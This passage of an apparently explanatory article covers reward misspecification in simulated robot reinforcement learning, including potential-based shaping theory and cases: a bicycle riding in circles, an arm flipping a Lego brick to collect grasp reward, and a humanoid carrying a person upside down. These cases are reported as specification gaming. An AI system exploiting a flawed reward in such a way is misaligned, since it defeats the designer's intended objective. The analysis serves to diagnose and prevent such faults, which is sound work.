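# Reward misspecification in simulated robot control: how designed rewards depart from intended behaviour

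## How a simulated robot is given a goal, and where the goal can go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total. Roboticists use it to make machines walk, grasp and balance because writing a reward is usually much easier than specifying every joint movement. But the reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants, and the two can differ. This mismatch is called reward misspecification, and it matters because only the reward guides the training.

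Most of this training happens in simulation. A physics engine such as MuJoCo, or a larger package such as NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, computes the motion of a model of the robot in steps of a few milliseconds, accounting for gravity, motor torques and contact with the ground. Simulated falls don't damage any hardware, and one graphics card can simulate thousands of copies of the robot at once. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the package, the package's predecessor, Isaac Gym, cut training times for complex tasks from days to hours.

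Speed matters partly because designers rarely get the reward right the first time. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) lists four usual steps: build a simulated environment, encode the desired behaviour in a reward, train, and put the result on the robot. In practice, people repeat the reward and training steps many times, because training is very good at finding behaviour that collects reward, and that behaviour is often odd in ways nobody foresaw.

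### The training loop

At each step the controller receives an observation, a list of numbers describing what the robot senses. For the walking robots in MuJoCo Playground the list holds the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's velocity, the joint positions and velocities, the previous action and, if someone is steering, the commanded speed. The policy, here a neural network, turns the observation into an action. In continuous control an action consists of real numbers rather than a choice from a menu. Here it sets a target angle for each joint, and a spring-like rule converts the target into a torque:

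$$\tau = k_p (q_{\text{des}} - q) - k_d \dot{q}$$

where $q$ is the joint's angle, $q_{\text{des}}$ the target, $\dot{q}$ the joint's velocity, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ fixed gains for stiffness and damping. The simulator then advances, computes a reward, and hands back the next observation.

One attempt at the task, from start to fall or time-out, is a trajectory (or episode), and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training maximises the expected return $J$, the average over random starting positions, sensor noise and the policy's own randomness. Kober, Bagnell and Peters, in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, give the two common versions, one for a task that stops after $H$ steps and one for a task with no fixed end:

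$$J = E\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} R_h\right] \qquad\text{or}\qquad J = E\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h R_h\right], \quad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ looks like a technical setting, but it is part of the goal because it reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one. At sixty decisions a second, a hundred steps take less than two seconds. Kober and colleagues warn that a low $\gamma$ produces short-sighted policies and can make the optimal controller unstable.

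Many algorithms then improve the policy by hill-climbing. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, each update is $\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \alpha \nabla_\theta J$. The algorithm estimates from trials which small change in the parameters would raise the return, then takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction. The designer's intention affects the update only to the extent that $R$ captures it.

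### What a designed reward looks like

A designed reward is nearly always a weighted sum, $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$. Each term $r_i$ measures one thing, and a negative weight $w_i$ makes that term a penalty. Isaac Lab's *Creating a Manager-Based RL Environment* gives a small, complete example, the cart-pole, in which a cart slides along a rail to keep a hinged pole upright. Its reward has five terms.

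| What the term measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| The episode is still running | +1.0 |
| The episode has ended in failure | −2.0 |
| Squared angle of the pole from upright | −1.0 |
| Speed of the cart | −0.01 |
| Speed of the pole's rotation | −0.005 |

Only the pole-angle term carries the label "primary task" in the code.

Walking rewards have the same form but more terms, and Zakka and colleagues list sixteen. The main one measures progress as $\exp(-\|v_{\text{cmd}} - v\|^2/\sigma)$, which equals 1 when the robot's velocity $v$ matches the commanded velocity $v_{\text{cmd}}$ and falls towards 0 as the difference grows. The others concern effort (torque, energy), posture (tilt, distance from a default pose) and contact (slipping feet, how high the feet lift). *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) divides a similar sum into a task part, which covers only how well the robot tracks speed and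 turning commands, and a style part, which covers everything else.

That division conflicts with the advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a goal should specify what to achieve and not how to achieve it, since most of a walking reward specifies how. Designers include the style terms anyway, because a speed term alone does not penalise a gait that shakes the gearboxes apart. But each style term assumes something about good movement, and the assumption may be wrong for the job. *LocoWM* (2026), on high-precision walking, penalises any tilt of the body in the first stage of training, then drops that penalty in the second stage and rewards the robot for leaning into its accelerations.

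Reward weights don't carry over well between robots. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) gives tracking the commanded speed twice the weight of tracking the commanded turn on three of Unitree's four-legged robots (1.5 against 0.75), but half the weight on the humanoid Unitree G1 (1.0 against 2.0).

A hypothetical robot with two gaits illustrates how much one weight can matter. It can walk at 1.0 metre a second, using 3 units of effort, or shuffle at 0.5 metres a second, using 1 unit. The reward at each step is speed minus the weight $w$ times effort.

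| Gait | Reward per step | At $w = 0.2$ | At $w = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | $1.0 - 3w$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Shuffle | $0.5 - w$ | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The ranking flips at $w = 0.25$, so perfect training yields a walking robot at $w = 0.2$ and a shuffling one at $w = 0.3$. Both settings look like a mild preference for saving energy, and a designer reading the code would have no particular reason to choose one over the other.

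### Why designers do not simply reward success

A sparse reward, which the robot receives only when it completes the task, would avoid most of these problems. It is also hard to misspecify because it depends only on a simple check, such as whether the ball is in the cup. But an untrained policy must succeed by chance before it can learn from the reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains that exploration in continuous control mostly consists of adding noise to the actions or keeping the policy's choices spread out. If no noisy attempt reaches the goal, every attempt returns zero, and the algorithm has no information about how to improve the policy.

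A rough calculation shows how long it could take to search a robot's state space. Kober and colleagues discuss a seven-jointed arm that bounces a ball on a racket, a task with 20 state variables, counting positions and velocities. Dividing each variable into ten levels gives $10^{20}$ cells. Zakka and colleagues simulate a four-legged robot on flat ground at about 417,000 steps a second on one data-centre graphics card, and at that rate visiting every cell would take more than seven million years. This exaggerates the difficulty, since a goal covers many cells and physics rules out many others, but even if the estimate is a million times too high, the search would still take more than seven years. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also cites a proof that one of the most common exploration rules, taking a random action some fixed fraction of the time,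 may need exponentially long to cover the state space.

Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate progress. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the robot trains on $R + F$, the task reward plus a shaping term, but the researcher still judges it by $R$ alone. Shaping therefore deliberately makes the training signal differ from the goal. A theorem identifies one form of $F$ that leaves the best policy unchanged, but an arbitrary progress bonus has no such guarantee. For example, a designer might reward a ball-bouncing arm for a small distance between the ball and its target height. Kober and colleagues point out that many locally optimal solutions would then just raise the racket with the ball resting on it.

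### Four causes of bad behaviour

When a trained robot behaves badly, the reward may be at fault, but there are at least three other possible causes: training may have failed to optimise a good reward, the simulator may permit something physically impossible, or the policy may have met a situation it never trained on. A video of the robot often isn't enough to tell which. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that, for rewards learned from human data, judging a reward by the policy it produces cannot distinguish a bad reward from a failed optimisation. The same is true of hand-written rewards.

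When a simulated robot learns an unintended behaviour, researchers can check whether the reward or the training is at fault by using the designed reward to score a trajectory of the intended behaviour under the same conditions. The trajectory can come from a hand-written controller, a demonstration or an earlier policy. If the learned behaviour scores higher, the reward ranks the two wrongly. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the reward ranks this pair correctly, and training failed to find the better option.

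The cart-pole shows how a failure of training can look like a bad reward. A pole hanging straight down is $\pi$ radians from upright and costs $\pi^2$, or about 9.9 points, at every step, against the single point the policy earns for keeping the episode going. The episode does not end when the pole falls. It ends when the cart leaves its track, and that costs 2 points, once. So a policy that cannot yet balance comes out ahead by driving the cart off the end. Someone who saw this might well conclude that the reward favours crashing. It doesn't: balancing earns close to one point a step for up to 300 steps and beats both alternatives easily. A run that settled on crashing would be stuck on a local optimum, which Kober and colleagues describe as the usual limit of methods that search only in the neighbourhood of the current policy. (Zakka and colleagues clip their total reward at zero, so quitting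 early never pays. The price is that all behaviours with a negative total look equally bad.)

Often there is no trajectory of the intended behaviour to score. The next best check is to keep the reward fixed and change the training, for example by using new random seeds, more exploration or a different optimiser. If the behaviour changes a lot, the training becomes a more likely cause of the problem. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) compared two versions of PPO, a standard algorithm, that differed only in the optimiser. It used 160 artificial control problems constructed so that the best achievable value is known exactly. With the same rewards, the variance of the shortfall from that value differed between the two versions by a factor of about 2.6.

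A simulated robot can earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. A DeepMind article on "specification gaming" describes a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Running the same policy with a finer time step, in another physics engine, or on hardware can help show whether a behaviour depends on such a flaw. If it does, it should disappear, while an ugly gait that merely scores well will usually remain, because real legs can do it too.

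Even small modelling errors in a simulator can cause trouble, because they accumulate over a movement until the real robot and the simulated one move differently. Menlo, the developer of a humanoid called Asimov, reports that changing the reward alone did not get its walking policy to work on the real robot, and that the policy became usable only after engineers made the simulated motors, timing and sensor readings more like the hardware's. This is one company's account of one robot, but it suggests that tuning reward weights may not fix a problem caused by inaccurate physics.

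A robot can also fail because it meets unfamiliar conditions. It did what the designer wanted during training and earned a high reward, but it fails on a slippery floor or with a heavy load. Zakka and colleagues try to prevent this by randomising friction, payload and sensor noise, and by training on flat ground before moving to rough terrain. The failure can be diagnosed by recreating the new conditions in the simulator and checking the reward. If the reward drops along with the performance, the policy hasn't learned to handle those conditions, and the obvious thing to try is further training under them. If the reward stays high while the robot does the wrong thing, the reward itself is at fault, and the fault didn't show under the original conditions. Gleave and colleagues raise the possibility that a reward may favour very different behaviour in an only slightly different environment.

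### Misspecification and hacking

A proxy is any computable quantity that stands in for the intended objective, and a designed reward is one kind of proxy. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the designed reward and the intended objective, and it exists in the reward as written, before any training. Reward hacking occurs when the robot's behaviour raises the proxy while the intended objective falls or goes unmet. To detect hacking in an experiment, researchers need a second measure, called the ground-truth reward, which they treat as the real objective.

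"Misspecification" has a broader and a narrower sense. DeepMind's researchers count the leg-hooking robot as a case of misspecification because they include the training environment in the task specification. The narrower sense covers only the reward, which is useful in practice because it separates faults that need different repairs.

A reward can be misspecified without being hacked. For the invented robot with the effort weight at 0.3, shuffling scores 0.2 and walking scores 0.1. Standing still scores 0, so a training run that finds walking first has made progress, and it may stay there if the gaits between a walk and a shuffle score worse than either. The designer then sees a walking robot and concludes that the reward is fine. DeepMind notes that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses. If the designer switched to a better algorithm and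 kept the same reward, the return could therefore rise because the robot had learned to shuffle.

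## A bicycle rewarded for riding towards its goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and then to ride to a goal. The first shaping reward they tried for riding to the goal made the bicycle ride in circles, though they eventually solved both tasks. The mistake in that reward can easily be worked out by hand, and a year later three other researchers found a general way to avoid it.

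### Balancing, then steering

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing task for readers of a Danish magazine. At each step the policy receives five numbers: the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they are turning. It then chooses how much torque to apply to the handlebars and how far to shift the centre of mass sideways, as a cyclist does by leaning. It has only nine combinations to choose from, so the task is not strictly continuous control, although it involves the same kind of physics. The simulated bicycle has a vertical front fork, which made the equations easier to derive but balancing harder to learn.

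The reward for balancing is −1 when the bicycle falls over and 0 at every other step. In *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv gives the target as 1,000 seconds without a fall, or 2.8 kilometres of riding, and the discount factor as 0.99. In one run, the longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. Across 40 learners, reaching the target took an average of about 500 falls. The signal is sparse, but an untrained cyclist falls so often that nearly every attempt provides something to learn from.

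Riding to a goal 1,000 metres away is harder to learn. A bicycle that falls after 7 metres never reaches the goal, and one that has learned to balance gets no reward for heading in one direction rather than another. Randløv and Alstrøm point out that the learner has to learn to balance and to ride to the goal at the same time, and they used shaping, a technique that reinforcement learning researchers had borrowed from behavioural psychology.

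Randløv and Alstrøm at first used a shaping reward to reward the bicycle for driving towards the goal, but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle then rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They explained, "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Their eventual solution used one neural network for balance and another for steering.

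### What a lap is worth

Suppose the reward is one point for every metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal. On a circle of radius $r$ around the start, the distance to the goal varies between $1000 - r$ and $1000 + r$ metres. The bicycle therefore gets $2r$ metres closer during one half of each lap and $2r$ metres farther away during the other.

| | Radius 20 m | Radius 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a lap | 126 m | 314 m |
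| Time for a lap at 2.8 m/s | 45 s | 112 s |
| Points per lap, no penalty for retreat | 40 | 100 |
| Points per lap, half a point off per metre of retreat | 20 | 50 |
| Points per lap, one point off per metre of retreat | 0 | 0 |

A straight ride to the goal earns 1,000 points, once. Circling earns more than that after 25 laps of the small circle or 10 of the large one. Both are 3.1 kilometres, or about 19 minutes of riding. A mild penalty for moving away from the goal only delays the point at which circling earns more. A penalty of more than a point a metre would cause the opposite problem, because the bicycle would lose points on any detour that took it away from the goal, even a necessary one.

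Klassen gives a smaller version with a row of positions leading to a goal. Each move along the row loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move along the row towards the goal. One move forward and one back now earn $(-1 + 3) + (-1) = 1$ point, so the bicycle gains points by moving back and forth. The 100 points for reaching the goal don't prevent this, because without discounting they are worth just as much after another round trip.

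Circling earns only $2r$ points for every $2\pi r$ metres, or about 0.32 points a metre, while riding straight to the goal earns one point a metre. Circling wins in the long run only because arriving stops the reward, and with a discount factor of 0.99, distant rewards hardly count. At an assumed ten decisions a second, even the small lap takes 450 steps, and a reward that far away keeps only about 1% of its weight. If Randløv and Alstrøm used a similar discount for the goal task, a bicycle far from the goal would have scored better by heading straight for it, and the circles were partly a failure of training. A half-trained policy could easily have fallen into circling, because a bicycle that holds a steady lean and steering angle rides in a circle, and half of every circle earned points. Near the goal, the reward is plainly at fault, whatever the discount. Unless arriving carries a large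 enough bonus, the bicycle scores more by turning away at the last moment and approaching again.

### Shaping with a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy as it was. Their answer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$, and pays the robot for the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$ by taking action $a$:

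$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The designer can choose any potential. For the bicycle, an obvious choice is minus the distance to the goal, which rises as the bicycle gets closer.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\gamma^{t+1} \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

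Each intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends survive. If the task goes on forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the robot started and on nothing it did afterwards. Every policy's expected return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount:

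$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s),$$

where $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ under the task reward alone, and $V'_\pi(s)$ is its expected return with shaping. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change which score is highest. It doesn't change the gaps either, and Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the positions in the row, a move forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a move back now subtracts 3. The total reward for a round trip is $(-1 + 3) + (-1 - 3) = -2$, the same as without shaping.

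The bicycle's lap comes out at zero too, if there is no discounting. With discounting the sum looks alarming at first. Take a 45-second lap that begins and ends 1,000 metres from the goal, again at ten decisions a second. With $\Phi$ equal to minus the distance and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaping rewards on that lap add up to

$$\gamma^{450}(-1000) - (-1000) \approx 989.$$

That is far more than the 40 points of the original scheme. But all the later laps add only another 11, so a bicycle that circles forever collects 1,000 points of shaping reward in total. A bicycle that rides straight to the goal, where the potential is 0, also collects exactly 1,000. The shaping no longer favours either bicycle, so which one scores higher depends only on the task reward.

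### In what sense no other form will do

Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that lacks the potential form may lead to a suboptimal policy.

The reason is simplest without discounting. Suppose a shaping reward adds up to zero around every loop. Then the total collected between two states is the same by every route, so the designer can define $\Phi(s)$ as the total collected on the way to $s$ from some fixed starting state, and the shaping reward is a difference of potentials. A shaping reward that cannot be written this way must therefore have a nonzero total around at least one loop. If the total is positive, the robot can earn points by going round the loop. If it is negative, there is a task where going round is worthwhile, but by less than the shaping takes away, so the best policy for the shaped reward wrongly avoids the loop.

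Some other bonuses are also safe. On a one-way track, where the bicycle cannot turn back, a bonus for each metre gained is safe because there are no loops to exploit. A designer who knows the task well may have quite a lot of freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. The potential form is the right choice when the designer can't be sure of the physics, which in robotics is most of the time.

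### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the optimal policy of the task reward stays optimal, even if the task reward is itself mistaken. Suppose the bicycle's only task reward is −1 for falling. A bicycle that circles forever without falling earns 0, the same as one that rides safely to the goal, and no choice of potential will make riding to the goal the better policy.

Adding a point for arrival helps little, because the goal is so far away that discounting removes almost all of the point's value. At 2.8 metres a second and ten decisions a second, the ride takes about 3,570 steps, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the point is worth $0.99^{3570}$, or roughly $3 \times 10^{-16}$, at the start. If heading for the goal raises the chance of a fall in the first ten seconds by even one in a trillion, the expected penalty outweighs the reward for arriving, and the best policy is to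 keep circling. Potential-based shaping leaves that policy optimal. Fixing the problem requires changing the task itself, for instance by raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999, at which the point for arrival keeps about 70% of its value.

Episodes that end also need care, because the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ no longer shrinks to zero. Suppose a designer defines the potential as the number of metres gained since the start and does not discount. A bicycle that rides 30 metres towards the goal and falls over gets 30 points from shaping and loses 1 for the fall. Its total of 29 is higher than the 0 earned by a bicycle that stays upright for the full 1,000 seconds and finishes where it began.

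The cure is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends the task. The step on which the bicycle falls then takes back the 30 points, and the fall costs 1 point, as it should. The step into the goal takes back everything too, which looks odd in a log of rewards but is correct: the reward for arriving belongs in the task reward. (The undiscounted version of the theorem in Klassen's slides assumes a single final state that every policy eventually reaches.)

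The theorem covers only the best policy, and in practice the biggest gap is between that policy and the one training finds. Suppose a long wall stands between the bicycle and the goal, and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. The bicycle then earns reward as it approaches the wall and loses some of it on the way round. The best policy still goes round, but a learner that explores too little may stay up against the wall for its entire training.

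A good potential, by contrast, can make learning almost trivial. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return available from state $s$ under the task reward, and set $\Phi = V^*$. The expected reward for a single step is then

$$E\left[R + \gamma V^*(s')\right] - V^*(s),$$

which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The learner can find the right action by comparing immediate rewards, without having to look further ahead.

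A designer who knew $V^*$ would not need to train anything, so designers have to approximate it in practice. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues estimated it in a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential is minus the number of cells to the goal, divided by 0.8. Ten cells from the goal, it is −12.5, since covering that distance should take about 12.5 moves.

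They built another potential for a grid in which the learner has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If $n$ is the number of flags collected so far and $t$ is a guess at the total number of steps needed, the potential is

$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t.$$

With $t = 50$, it starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. Designers give robot arms similar staged rewards for completing parts of a job, but here a robot cannot collect the same 10 points twice by undoing its progress and repeating it.

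### Learning the potential

Writing a potential for a grid is easy, but nobody can write down $V^*$ for a robot with a dozen joints. Several groups have therefore tried to learn the potential from data or advice, but doing so can lose the guarantee.

In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning any advice into a potential. A person supplies the advice as a reward, such as a point for moving right or down in a grid whose goal is at the bottom right. The algorithm learns the potential from this advice, starting from zero, while it learns the task. Their proposal included a proof that the best policy would stay the same.

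Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in that proof. (Harutyunyan is one of the co-authors.) The learned potential $\Phi(s, a)$ depends on the action as well as the state. Once it has moved away from zero, the amount that shaping subtracts from the return differs between actions in the same state, so it can change their ranking. There is another way to see the trouble. The update rule pushes the potential towards values that satisfy

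$$\Phi(s, a) = -R_{\text{advice}}(s, a) + \gamma \Phi(s', a').$$

Rearranged, this gives $\gamma \Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a) = R_{\text{advice}}(s, a)$. Once the potential has converged, the shaping reward equals the advice reward, without the protection the potential was supposed to add.

The original experiments did not reveal this because the advice in them was good. In a 20-by-20 grid the advice pointed towards the goal, and in a cart-pole task it rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Behboudian and colleagues repeated both experiments and again found faster learning. The problem appears with misleading advice, which can leave the learner with a worse policy. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but good advice no longer sped up learning once it was applied. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the choice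 of actions towards the advice early in training, then gradually reduces that bias to zero.

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, learn the potential from recorded data before the robot's own training begins. They address the problem that whoever or whatever produced the recordings may have had information the robot lacks. Their example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a full observation of 11 numbers. The controller that produced the recordings receives all 11, but the learner does not receive the angle of the thigh joint. Without that number, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, performed less than half as well as it did with the full observation.

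The missing angle also makes the recordings misleading. A hard push may look excellent in some state because the recorded controller pushed hard only when the thigh was in the right position. A learner that cannot see the thigh would also push hard when it was in the wrong position. Estimating $V^*$ from such data in the ordinary way can therefore give badly biased potentials.

Juliani and colleagues estimate an upper bound $\overline{V}$ on the optimal value instead:

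$$\overline{V}(s) = \max_x \Big[ P(x|s)\big(\tilde{R}(s,x) + \gamma E[\overline{V}(s')]\big) + \big(1 - P(x|s)\big)\big(b + \gamma \max_{s'} \overline{V}(s')\big) \Big].$$

Here $x$ is an action, $P(x|s)$ is how often the recorded controller chose it in state $s$, $\tilde{R}$ is the average reward that followed, and $b$ is the largest possible reward. The formula uses the average reward for the fraction of the time the controller chose the action, and the largest possible reward for the rest. If the controller chose an action 80% of the time, the average reward was 50 and the largest possible reward is 100, the bound for that action is $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 100 = 60$.

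This formula is hard to use in continuous control because the probability of choosing any one exact torque is zero. The researchers replace $P(x|s)$ with a fitted bell curve, average over the recorded actions instead of searching for the best one, and look for good outcomes only among states near the current one. After these approximations, the trained network may no longer be a true upper bound. The guarantee about the best policy still holds, because the telescoping sum works for any bounded potential that stays fixed during training, even one computed from 10 of Hopper's 11 numbers.

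They tested the method on MuJoCo tasks and on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand, after hiding part of the robot's state. It consistently outperformed soft actor-critic without shaping and two versions with potentials learned by methods that ignore the hidden information. This is good evidence that a learned potential can speed up training when the data are flawed.

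## A robot arm rewarded stage by stage for stacking Lego bricks

Many jobs for a robot arm take several skills in a fixed order. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a sparse reward for stacking, so they added a reward for each stage of the job. While designing those rewards, they encountered three unwanted behaviours. They also found that the sparse reward was enough if the arm began its attempts partway through the job.

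### The task

The arm is a MuJoCo model of the Jaco, a commercial robot arm. It has nine degrees of freedom, six in the arm and three in the fingers, and the policy sets the velocity of each joint every 50 milliseconds. An attempt lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The policy observes the joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and how far each brick is from the point where the fingertips would meet if the hand closed.

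The sparse reward is 1 at every step on which one brick sits on the other, and 0 otherwise. Popov and colleagues first split the job into two tasks, each with its own sparse reward. In the first, the arm had to lift a brick off the table. In the second, it started with the brick in its gripper and had to stack it. Random movements sometimes completed each task, so the arm could learn both. But random movements almost never produced a grasp, a lift and an accurate placement in a single attempt, and the arm made no progress on the full task.

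Learning even the halves of the task depended heavily on the training algorithm, which was a modified version of DDPG, a standard method for continuous control. The original DDPG updates its neural networks once per step, and after a million steps it had apparently learned nothing about stacking a brick from the gripper. With the same reward but 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 steps.

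### A reward for each stage

For the full task, Popov and colleagues built a reward out of these parts:

| Stage | What the simulator checks | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the brick | Distance from the fingertips' meeting point to the brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Reached | The meeting point is inside a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasped | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
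| Approaching the stacking site | Distance from the lifted brick to its place on the other brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stacked | The brick is in its place on the other brick | 1.0 |

At each step the arm earns only the reward for the highest stage it has reached, and it keeps earning that reward while it stays there. The two approach terms have the form $1 - \tanh^2(wd)$, where $d$ is the distance and $w$ is a constant, so each term equals 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. An arm that has lifted the brick therefore earns $0.25 + 0.25\,(1 - \tanh^2(wd))$ a step.

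Popov and colleagues added the parts of the reward one group at a time. With rewards for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it still didn't learn to stack, probably because an arm holding the brick earned 0.25 wherever it carried the brick. The arm learned the full task only when they included the approach terms, and it did so in fewer than 10 million steps.

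The arm earns these rewards for staying in a stage, not just for advancing to it, so they aren't potential-based and aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### What the arm did instead

Popov and colleagues describe the three unwanted behaviours in one sentence and show examples in a video. They don't give the exact reward that produced each one, so the calculations here use the published reward.

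In one case the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The grasp reward depends only on the brick's height, so any grip that lifts the brick earns it, including one with a finger in the way of the brick below. But the published reward still ranks stacking above holding. An arm that holds the brick for the whole attempt earns at most 75 points, while one that stacks it by step 60 earns 90 points from stacking alone. The problem therefore more likely arises in training. The policy learns to grasp long before it learns to stack, and by then switching to a better grip means putting the brick down and losing the reward for holding it.

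In another case the arm held the brick but would not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose the arm is holding the brick next to the stacking site with $T$ steps left. If it keeps holding, it earns $0.5T$. If it tries to stack, it earns nothing for $k$ steps and then 1 point a step with probability $p$, for an average of about $p(T - k)$. Ignoring discounting, trying is worthwhile only if

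$$p > \frac{0.5\,T}{T - k}.$$

With $T = 100$ and $k = 10$, the arm needs a success rate above about 0.56. These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the experiment, but they make it possible to see what would change the arm's choice:

| Change to the example | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Only 20 steps left | 1.00 |
| No approach term, so holding earns 0.25 | 0.28 |
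| After a failure, the arm is holding the brick at the site again within 20 steps | 0.27 |
| Stacking earns 4 a step | 0.14 |

The approach term made stacking learnable, but it also doubles the success rate needed to make stacking worth trying. The reward still favours stacking for a policy that can do it reliably. But a policy early in training almost always fails, and if it learns to hold on to the brick instead, it gets no practice at stacking.

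ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, part of a current package of simulated manipulation tasks, avoids the gap with a similar staged reward. Holding the cube earns up to 5 of a possible 8 points a step, proportionally more than in the Lego task. But the arm earns at least 6 once the cube is in place, even with the gripper still closed, and more as the gripper opens. It earns all 8 once it has let go and the cube is still. If all goes well, the reward never has to fall between holding the cube and releasing it.

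Bonuses for finishing a stage can also help. *FlowDPG* (2026), on training robots for real-world manipulation, tested a reward with three parts: progress within a stage, a bonus for completing each stage, and a final bonus. The task included opening a case, handling its pods, closing the case and putting it down. Without the stage bonuses, the policy had little reason to finish a stage rather than hover near its end, and it ended at 76% stage coverage. With only the final bonus, coverage dropped to 60%. The robot often skipped the pods and put the closed case straight down, because a closed case looks much the same before and after the work.

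### The flipped brick

The best-known of the three behaviours is flipping the brick over. Popov and colleagues say only that the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick". The DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down without picking it up.

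The wording of *Specification gaming* suggests that the reward grew with height, which would make it odd that the arm didn't put the upside-down brick on top of the other one. Krakovna explained in the comments on the LessWrong copy that the arm earned a fixed reward for grasping whenever the brick's bottom face was more than 3 cm up. Stacking the brick upside down would have taken more work for the same grasping reward.

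According to the 2017 paper's reward table, roughly, a brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. This assumption failed. At 0.25 points a step, an arm that flips the brick after 20 steps earns 32.5 points by the end of the attempt. A reliable stacker would earn far more, but for an arm that can't stack yet, flipping the brick is an easier way to earn the grasping reward.

Krakovna and colleagues use the case to argue that final outcomes are hard to specify. They suggest also requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Those conditions are sensible for a stacked brick, but the faulty reward was for grasping, an intermediate stage. It needed a better test of whether the arm was holding the brick. ManiSkill checks whether the gripper is grasping the cube, so lifting or tipping the cube by other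 means doesn't count.

A reward based on an object's position can go wrong in the same way when the robot has to carry the object. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. Their baseline policies earned reward for moving the person closer to the chair. Of the five baseline policies trained on the longer version of the task, one carried the person upside down by the ankles, two threw the person into the air, one flipped the person through a full circle, and one succeeded.

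Miller and colleagues multiply the transport reward by a gate,

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d - d_0)/k}},$$

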